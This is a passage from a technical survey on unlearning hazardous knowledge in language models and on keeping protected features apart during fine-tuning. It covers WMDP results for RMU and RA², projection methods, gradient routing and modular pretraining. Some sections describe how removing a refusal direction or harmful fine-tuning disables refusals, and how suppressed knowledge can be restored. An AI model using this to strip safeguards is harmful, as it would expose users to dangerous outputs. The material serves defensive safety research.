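The adapter's columns start along directions in which outputs are large on the forget set and comparatively small on the retain set, so the adapter initially affects the forget set more.

Xiao and colleagues compared versions of Zephyr-7B that kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. With gradient difference, which raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text, average WMDP accuracy fell from 54.6% to 47.7%. Adding only the penalty brought it to 40.4%, adding only the new starting point to 39.9%, and adding both to 35.1%. The combination is a large improvement over gradient difference, but in experiments by Chen and colleagues, RMU brought the same model to 28.4% while keeping 97% of its original MMLU score.

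The penalty also left the adapter far from perpendicular to the protected directions. In a separate experiment with Llama 2 7B, Xiao and colleagues measured 1 minus the average squared cosine between the columns of B and those of P. The penalty raised this from 0.82 to 0.87. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score more than 0.999, so the adapter still wrote heavily in directions used for the retain text.

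### A first-order guarantee

Geometric-disentanglement unlearning applies the projection to gradients of the retain loss. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, start from the standard approximation for a small change Δ in the weights:

L_retain(θ + Δ) ≈ L_retain(θ) + g_r · Δ

Here g_r is the gradient of the retain loss. If Δ is perpendicular to the gradient of every retain example, the second term is zero for all of them, so to a first approximation none of their losses change. The method therefore collects gradients from retain examples, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them, and puts these in the columns of U. It replaces the forget gradient g_f with

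g_f − UUᵀg_f

and leaves the gradient for the retain loss as it is. Of all the small steps of a given length that satisfy the condition, a step against this projected gradient reduces the forget loss fastest.

Zhou and colleagues define right angles in terms of Adam's rescaling so that the rescaling doesn't undo the projection. This adds factors to their formula.

The guarantee covers only the first-order change in the retain loss. Suppose the retain loss is θ₁ + θ₂² and both weights start at zero. The gradient is (1, 0), so a step of 0.1 in θ₂ is orthogonal to it but raises the loss by 0.01. At the new point the gradient is (1, 0.2), so the permitted direction has changed. In general, the rise from one step is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. Halving the step length cuts that bound to a quarter, but training then needs twice as many steps to travel as far. The ordinary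 retain gradient can offset the rise if the steps are small enough.

Null-space projection, by contrast, keeps a layer's outputs on protected inputs exactly the same however far the weights move. Geometric disentanglement also computes its gradients from a small batch of retain examples, so even its first-order guarantee covers only what that batch represents.

The method can be added to many unlearning losses, and it helped most on TOFU, a test of forgetting facts about invented authors. Zhou and colleagues measured how readily a model reproduced the facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained with the SimNPO loss to forget 10% of the authors, scored 0.18 on forgotten authors and 0.46 on retained ones. Adding the projection improved both forgetting and retention, lowering the first score to 0.11 and raising the second to 0.54.

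On WMDP cybersecurity, the projection's effects were small or mixed. SimNPO removed almost none of Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity knowledge, with WMDP accuracy at 41.8% with the projection and 41.9% without it. For another loss, NPO, the projection raised MMLU from 54.2% to 55.2% but also raised WMDP from 34.6% to 36.7%. Without the projection, a third loss, WGA, reduced MMLU to 25.5%, about chance. The projection restored MMLU to 55.0% but raised WMDP from 24.6% to 38.2%.

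### Damage close to the removed subject

MMLU and Wikipedia text are mostly far from the removed subject, and the drop in ordinary biology under RMU suggests that the damage is concentrated in closely related subjects. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RA²* by keeping the question harmless and changing only its context. They inserted content from the forget set into an MMLU question in one test, and in another they placed a WMDP question before the MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer.

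These are averages over ten runs with Zephyr-7B. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with adversarial training.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |

RMU lowered the model's score on MMLU, a standard benchmark, by only 1.6 points. But when a WMDP question came before the test question, the RMU model's accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the original model's fell by only about 2 points. Of the three unlearning methods, RMU-LAT had the highest MMLU score but the lowest score when a WMDP question came first. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the green pigment in plants, but produced gibberish when a preface mentioned biosecurity.

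Ling and colleagues attribute this to the random target that RMU pushes hidden states toward. That target lies far from anything the later layers normally process, so the hidden states of any prompt that partly activates the forgotten subject can end up there too.

RA² moves the hidden states of forget-set tokens towards hidden states that the model produces on ordinary text. It keeps 5,000 reference points from the retain set. For each forget token, it finds the three nearest points and increases the hidden state's cosine similarity with them, giving closer points more weight. A second loss anchors the retain set one layer higher.

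An ablation supports the idea that the direction of the push matters. Ling and colleagues reversed its sign, moving forget states away from the reference points. Scores on WMDP biology and MMLU barely changed, at 29.5% and 57.1%, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. The standard scores alone would not have revealed this difference between the two updates.

RA² reduced the damage, but accuracy after a WMDP question was still 14 points below the original model's. On Qwen3-8B, this accuracy fell from 73.0% to 50.6% with RA² and to 44.5% with RMU. RA²'s advantage may be smaller outside WMDP. When the task was to forget passages from books, RA² scored 55.4 on questions about retained knowledge, compared with 56.8 for RMU-LAT, 53.2 for RMU and 66.9 for the original model.

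### Side effects of the direction

If the target's direction matters for nearby questions, it may also matter for unrelated behaviour. Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector with directions for known concepts, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They found each direction with a linear probe, then trained the model to shift its hidden states on the forget set along that direction. In a second version, they trained the model to remove those states' component along the direction. Both versions also trained the model to keep its hidden states on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

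The effects spread beyond the forget set. Adding the refusal direction on WMDP's forget texts made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless instruction in the test, compared with 3.8% before. Its WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, while MMLU fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so this would count as successful unlearning by the two usual scores.

By contrast, removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%, and the model still scored 38.4% on WMDP. A developer who used this version to make a model safer would disable its main safeguard and leave much of the dangerous knowledge accessible.

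Other directions had similar effects. Adding a truthfulness direction to Zephyr-7B raised its score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 39.0% to 44.9%, and removing it lowered the score to 26.1%. Dang and colleagues also improved performance on tasks such as naming a country's capital without being told to.

Adding a random vector usually changed these behaviours only slightly. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction, so it rarely strengthens one concept much. In one run, however, Mistral-7B gave an answer other than "positive" or "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, compared with none before training. It scored 25.3% on WMDP and 51.3% on MMLU.

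With any target, the change leaks in some form beyond the forget texts, and the experiments with known concepts make this visible. The loss rewards a change only on the forget texts, and the anchor covers only Wikipedia, so neither covers chat instructions. A developer can measure how far the change has spread by counting refusals if the target is a refusal direction, but would not know which behaviour to check if the direction were random.

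### Suppression or deletion

A model with a low WMDP score no longer gives the right answers, but it may still contain the knowledge. RMU seems especially likely to leave the knowledge in place because it doesn't change most of the model's weights. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge. Atil and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further training restored knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

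Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to tell the two apart by restoring features. They took image classifiers pretrained on a large set of photographs and fine-tuned to recognise ten classes, and applied 12 methods to make the classifier forget one class, such as birds. They then used SAEs to find latents specific to that class. In the original model, removing the bird latents lowered accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.

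For each of these latents, they then replaced the activation in the unlearned model with

s_unlearned + 10 × (s_original − s_unlearned)

and passed the rebuilt hidden state to the remaining layers. If the classifier recognised birds again, they counted the ability as suppressed. If it did not, they counted it as deleted.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods. Restoration took place at layer 10, the latest of the three layers tested.

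| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SalUn (changes selected weights) | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restoration brought accuracy above 80% in both experiments for eight of the 12 methods. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods leave the class's features in the middle layers and only stop the model from using them in its answer.

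The test does not quite establish this, because it restores activations taken from the original model and amplified tenfold. A positive result shows that the later layers still respond to the bird features when someone supplies them, but the unlearned model may no longer compute those features from a picture of a bird. Restoring the features from the unlearned model's own hidden states would be a stricter test.

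The retrained model started again from the pretrained network and never saw the forgotten class during fine-tuning. Unlearning methods often try to match such a model, yet it failed the test almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features for birds that the network had already learned in pretraining. If so, the test measures whether a concept is absent from the whole network, which is a much stricter goal than removing the influence of one fine-tuning dataset. Alternatively, the amplified features may be strong enough to produce the forgotten label in almost any network descended from the same pretrained model.

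EU-K's score of zero is also ambiguous. Resetting layers may have deleted the features, or the rebuilt layers may encode birds differently and be unable to use activations from the original model. This restoration test is harder to apply to language models, because a fact about a virus has no single class label by which to choose its latents. No one has yet shown that the test works on language models.

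## What happens when protected and changeable features overlap?

Protecting one feature while changing another is easiest when their directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, protecting one also limits how much the other can change. The size of that limit follows from simple geometry, but researchers disagree about how much real features overlap, especially those involved in safety.

### The cost of overlap

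Suppose p is the unit vector for a protected feature, t is the unit vector for a feature the task needs to strengthen, and their cosine is 0.6. Moving a hidden state one unit along t raises the reading along p by 0.6. A hard projection prevents this by removing the overlapping part of the move:

t − (p·t)p = t − 0.6p

The reading along p now stays fixed, but the reading along t rises by only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Training can recover the full change by moving 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as far in the permitted direction. The hidden state then moves 1.25 units, compared with 1 unit without the constraint, which can disturb unlisted features more.

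For any cosine c, the projection leaves 1 − c² of the intended change, and recovering all of it takes a move of length 1/√(1 − c²):

| Cosine | Intended change left | Length of move needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |

Joad and colleagues found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for different kinds of refusal. Holding a model's safety refusals fixed while changing how it refuses incomplete questions could therefore remove between 16% and 36% of the intended movement.

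Protecting more directions leaves less of the intended change. In two dimensions, suppose we protect (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A move (a, b) leaves the first reading unchanged only if a = 0, and then leaves the second unchanged only if b = 0. The hidden state therefore cannot move, even though the two protected directions are not perpendicular. In a space of m dimensions, protecting any m directions prevents all movement if none is a combination of the others. Protecting a smaller number k of random directions leaves 1 − k/m of the intended change on average.

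Superposition makes overlap between protected and changeable features a practical problem. If an SAE dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, protecting about 6% of the latents could keep the whole hidden state from changing.

A method can avoid this by protecting less strictly. Only a few latents are active on any one input, so it can protect just those and leave the other directions free to change. It can also allow small changes in each reading, which may do no harm if weak signals don't affect later layers. Neither option guarantees that every listed feature stays fixed on every input.

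### Does safety have its own subspace?

Several defences assume that safety training changes a model's weights along directions that ordinary learning mostly leaves alone. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

They looked for safety in two kinds of weight update. One was the difference between a chat model and the base model it came from. The other came from fine-tuning a base model only on answers labelled safe in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers about sensitive subjects. They factored each update into singular components and used its k leading output directions as the columns of U. For a later fine-tuning update Δ, they could then keep the part inside this candidate safety subspace or remove it:

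Δ_parallel = UUᵀΔ,  Δ_orthogonal = (I − UUᵀ)Δ

Two control versions of the tests replaced the leading directions, one with random directions from the same update and the other with directions from a random matrix.

The researchers first fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics examples and on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The subspace held no more of the harmful update than of the mathematical one, which suggests that it is not specific to safety. For both updates, the share of the squared size it held grew in proportion to k, and random subspaces held just as much.

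The leading directions had more effect on behaviour than random directions from the same alignment update. The table shows the results when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after mathematics training. Harm is a language model's average rating, from 1 (least harmful) to 5, of answers to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy, chat model / full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harm, chat model / full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
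|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 / 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 / 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 / 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 / 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 / 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because changing the weights along them affects behaviour most. The table supports this well for the two smallest models. In the larger ones, the leading directions raised harm clearly more than random ones did, but accuracy differed by only a point. On Llama 2 7B, the leading quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harm and 40% of the full rise in accuracy, compared with 10% and 30% for the random quarter. The subspace may therefore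 be somewhat more relevant to safety than to mathematics, though it is not exclusive to safety.

To test whether they could filter out harm, the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update inside the supposed safety subspace. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harm fell together. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harm fell at a similar rate. Targeting the subspace was therefore no better than shrinking the update at random. The rates are difficult to check because the published table for this experiment is labelled as the parallel projection.

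### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere other than in the leading directions of these updates. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with each other. For each one, they took enough leading directions to cover a chosen share of its squared size. With the directions of two updates as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, their overlap is

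‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The value is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Random subspaces of d-dimensional space would score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

If safety had its own subspace, the updates from alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap strongly, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most. In the main comparison, that pair was the harmful and mathematical updates, perhaps partly because both came from brief fine-tuning of the same chat model with similar settings. Alignment was a much longer process that began from the base model.

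Even more surprisingly, the update from the researchers' own safety training overlapped most with the mathematical update. But this training had not made the models very safe. The safety-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harm, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the ordinary chat model. The training may have improved safety too little for the comparison to mean much.

The researchers also applied the overlap measure to hidden states. They ran 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each chat model and its fine-tuned versions. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, so the researchers found no sign of a distinct region for harmful content.

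This measure can miss a clear distinction. Suppose every harmful prompt produces the hidden state (10, 1) and every harmless one produces (10, −1). The leading directions of the two sets are nearly parallel, with an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second coordinate always tells them apart. Subtracting each set's average first would not help, because that removes the difference between them. Cao and colleagues found that simple linear probes could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in models that had stopped refusing. The two results are compatible because hidden states can share most of their directions and still differ reliably along one.

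The weight-space findings are more robust. They recurred when the researchers projected single layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and when they trained Llama 3.2 1B for safety with direct preference optimisation instead. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU scores stayed steady after projection and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the results.

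### The argument against subspace defences

A defence that filters weight updates can remove harm selectively only if harmful changes occupy different directions from useful ones. In these experiments, the directions that mattered most for harmful changes also mattered for useful ones. By this argument, filtering limits how much a model's behaviour changes but does little to control whether the change is good or bad. Ponkshe and colleagues name Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as methods that depend on the assumption they tested.

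An experiment by Lu and colleagues adds to the case against blocking particular directions. They fine-tuned a model on harmful data with a rank-one LoRA adapter, BAᵀ, keeping A fixed at a random vector and training only B, and safety still broke down. Two random vectors in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so there must be many nearly independent ways to produce the same harmful behaviour, and a defence that blocks a few of them doesn't block the rest.

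Even so, projection-based defences have sometimes worked better than the argument implies. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA made Llama 8B safer with almost no loss of accuracy, though it did not help every model.

### Protecting inputs and tested directions

The best reply is that a method can protect safety without finding weight changes that affect only safety. GuardSpace, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps each layer's outputs on its protected harmful prompts the same whatever the adapter learns, so the adapter cannot affect those prompts by any route, including the random ones that Lu and colleagues used. Harmful prompts may use directions that also carry grammar or mathematics. Protecting those directions would then somewhat limit what the adapter can learn, but the protection would still work.

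Protecting some directions from change seems to have done little harm to task performance in practice, since GuardSpace's projection barely lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Niu and colleagues also succeeded with the reverse, protecting general tasks during safety training. A task that needed more of the protected directions would probably lose more accuracy.

RefusalGuard, from Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, relies on directions that researchers have tested by intervention, and it also preserved refusal with only a small loss of accuracy. But a direction shown to affect refusal may also affect other behaviors. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination.

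Ponkshe and colleagues narrow the disagreement considerably in an appendix on activation steering. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a given model at particular layers, but they deny that this shows there is a single subspace that is specific to safety and stays in place under fine-tuning.

GuardSpace needs neither property, because it protects the model's responses to particular inputs. RefusalGuard, however, assumes that refusal will continue to depend on the original model's directions. The study's findings are therefore strongest against methods that sort weight changes into safe and unsafe, and much weaker against methods that preserve a particular response. The study covers only linear subspaces, so it leaves open whether a curved region of weight or activation space could separate safety from other learning.

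### Training a model to keep subjects apart

If overlap in a finished model makes selective change difficult, another option is to reduce the overlap during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking (SGTM). SGTM is a form of gradient routing, in which researchers decide which weights each kind of training data may update.

In the main experiment, they trained a language model with 254 million parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to isolate. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then treated articles in three ways:

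- For biology articles, the whole network runs but only the reserved weights change.
- For a random 10% of other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and may change any weight.

After training, setting the reserved weights to zero removes most of the biology.

The method still works when labels are incomplete. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also mostly updates those weights, an effect researchers call absorption. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, researchers tried to isolate Spanish while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens.

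Shilov and colleagues express the drop in performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation. The weak filter removes only biology articles from the training data, and the strict filter also removes articles on the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Biology (should be high) | Related subjects | General knowledge |
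|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improve general knowledge because they use the saved computation to train on more general text. SGTM reduces general knowledge a little and related knowledge a lot, though strict filtering reduces related knowledge much more.

SGTM was much harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology again, the model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps to recover an ordinary model's biology loss. The SGTM model took 350 steps, as many as the strictly filtered model.

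These settings have another drawback for a developer who wants to keep a version of the model that knows biology. The penalty for biology was already 85% before the reserved weights were removed, so the full model had never learned the subject well. Looser settings reduced the penalty before removal to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after removal to 88%, so more biology knowledge remained. All these results come from small models and measure loss on text, which may not reflect how well a model could help with a dangerous task.

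### Does less overlap reduce the damage?

Researchers can also use SGTM to vary entanglement deliberately. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with the same architecture and Wikipedia data, applying SGTM during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They kept the reserved weights after training, then used ordinary unlearning methods to remove biology from each model.

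To check that the overlap had changed, they averaged each text's final-layer hidden states and compared the resulting vectors for biology and unrelated subjects. The two groups were further apart with more SGTM on all three distance measures, with the largest change between the 40% and 60% models. Unrelated and related subjects also moved apart, but by about a quarter to a third as much. Biology hidden in the related articles may explain this smaller shift.

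The researchers used three unlearning methods. WGA raises the loss on biology and lowers it on other text. WDR trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values, and RMU disrupts hidden states on biology. The table compares the most disentangled models with the one trained without SGTM, when each model's biology loss had risen by 0.4.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
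|---|---|---|
| WGA | About a quarter as much | About a quarter as much |
| RMU | About a quarter as much | No clear difference |
| WDR | About three quarters as much | Slightly less, within the margin of error |

Lower entanglement clearly helped with WGA, but the improvement with WDR was within the margin of error for unrelated subjects. RMU did little damage to any model, so its fourfold improvement was small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

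Performance still fell more on subjects related to biology than on unrelated ones. The related subjects are the closest to biology, and none of the unlearning methods trained on them to preserve performance. SGTM had also separated them from biology only about two thirds as much as it had separated the unrelated subjects.

This experiment is better evidence than earlier comparisons, which changed the data or the unlearning method instead of the model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. For example, it concentrates biology knowledge in particular weights, so unlearning may be easier because the knowledge is in one place rather than because its representations overlap less with others.

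The models may also have differed in how much biology they had learned. Shilov and colleagues found that a model trained entirely with SGTM learned the subject poorly, so the same rise in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting in every model. Matching the models on their original biology loss would help rule this out.

### Modules that developers can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward block. The block's output is

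h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always updates the virology module and updates the core only some of the time. A developer can later switch the module off for most users and leave it on for approved researchers.

In a test with four sensitive subjects, one 800-million-parameter GRAM model performed about as well as five separate models trained on filtered data, with a fifth as much training. Its advantage over filtering was clearest when half the training data had no subject labels. In the subjects it was supposed to lack, it then performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The separation did not weaken as models grew to 5 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

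LoRA adapters trained on a frozen core that had never seen the sensitive subjects did about as well when the data had full labels. Switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without loss. *Modular Pretraining* leaves open whether later instruction or safety training would preserve the separation. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but the company has not applied it to any Claude model.

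Gradient routing can also begin after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes routing updates into adapters on a frozen pretrained model. The largest models in its experiments had 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning.

None of these methods can separate two abilities that depend on the same knowledge. For example, making vaccines and making biological weapons both require knowledge of viruses. If that knowledge is in the core, it remains available for misuse, and if it is in the module, switching the module off also removes the legitimate ability. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases, whatever the method.

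### Reserving coordinates for chosen features

SGTM and GRAM separate weights, while Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, separate features by giving each one its own coordinates. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 hidden-state coordinates in Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, for five features: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They call the reserved coordinates a feature fence.

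They fine-tuned the whole model on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text labeled for these features. At first, they wrote the correct values into the reserved coordinates at every layer so the model could learn to use them. The correct value was a fixed positive number when the feature was relevant and zero otherwise. They then stopped writing the values in and penalized the squared difference between the model's own values and the correct ones. The penalty grew during training, which gradually made the model supply the values itself.

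These coordinates can control what the finished model writes. When Ye and Cui switched "animals" off and "food" on, the model answered a question about its favourite animal by talking about cooking. They do not report how often this control works.

The separation was also incomplete. Ye and Cui trained linear probes to detect each feature, first from all coordinates of the original model and then from only the unreserved coordinates of the new one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 71.9%, while accuracy for finance, which had no reserved coordinates, fell from 87.0% to 85.4%. Some of the information had therefore moved into the reserved coordinates, but copies remained elsewhere. For programming, a probe using only the unreserved coordinates was still 93.2% accurate. Fine-tuning could still change those copies if only the reserved coordinates were frozen.

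Separate coordinates are perpendicular, and protecting 16 of them removes only 0.5% of the space. But reserving coordinates leaves less capacity for other features. In Ye and Cui's experiments, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved coordinates, and to 12.22 with 128. They did not fine-tune the model on a new task afterwards, so it is unknown whether the features would stay in their reserved coordinates.
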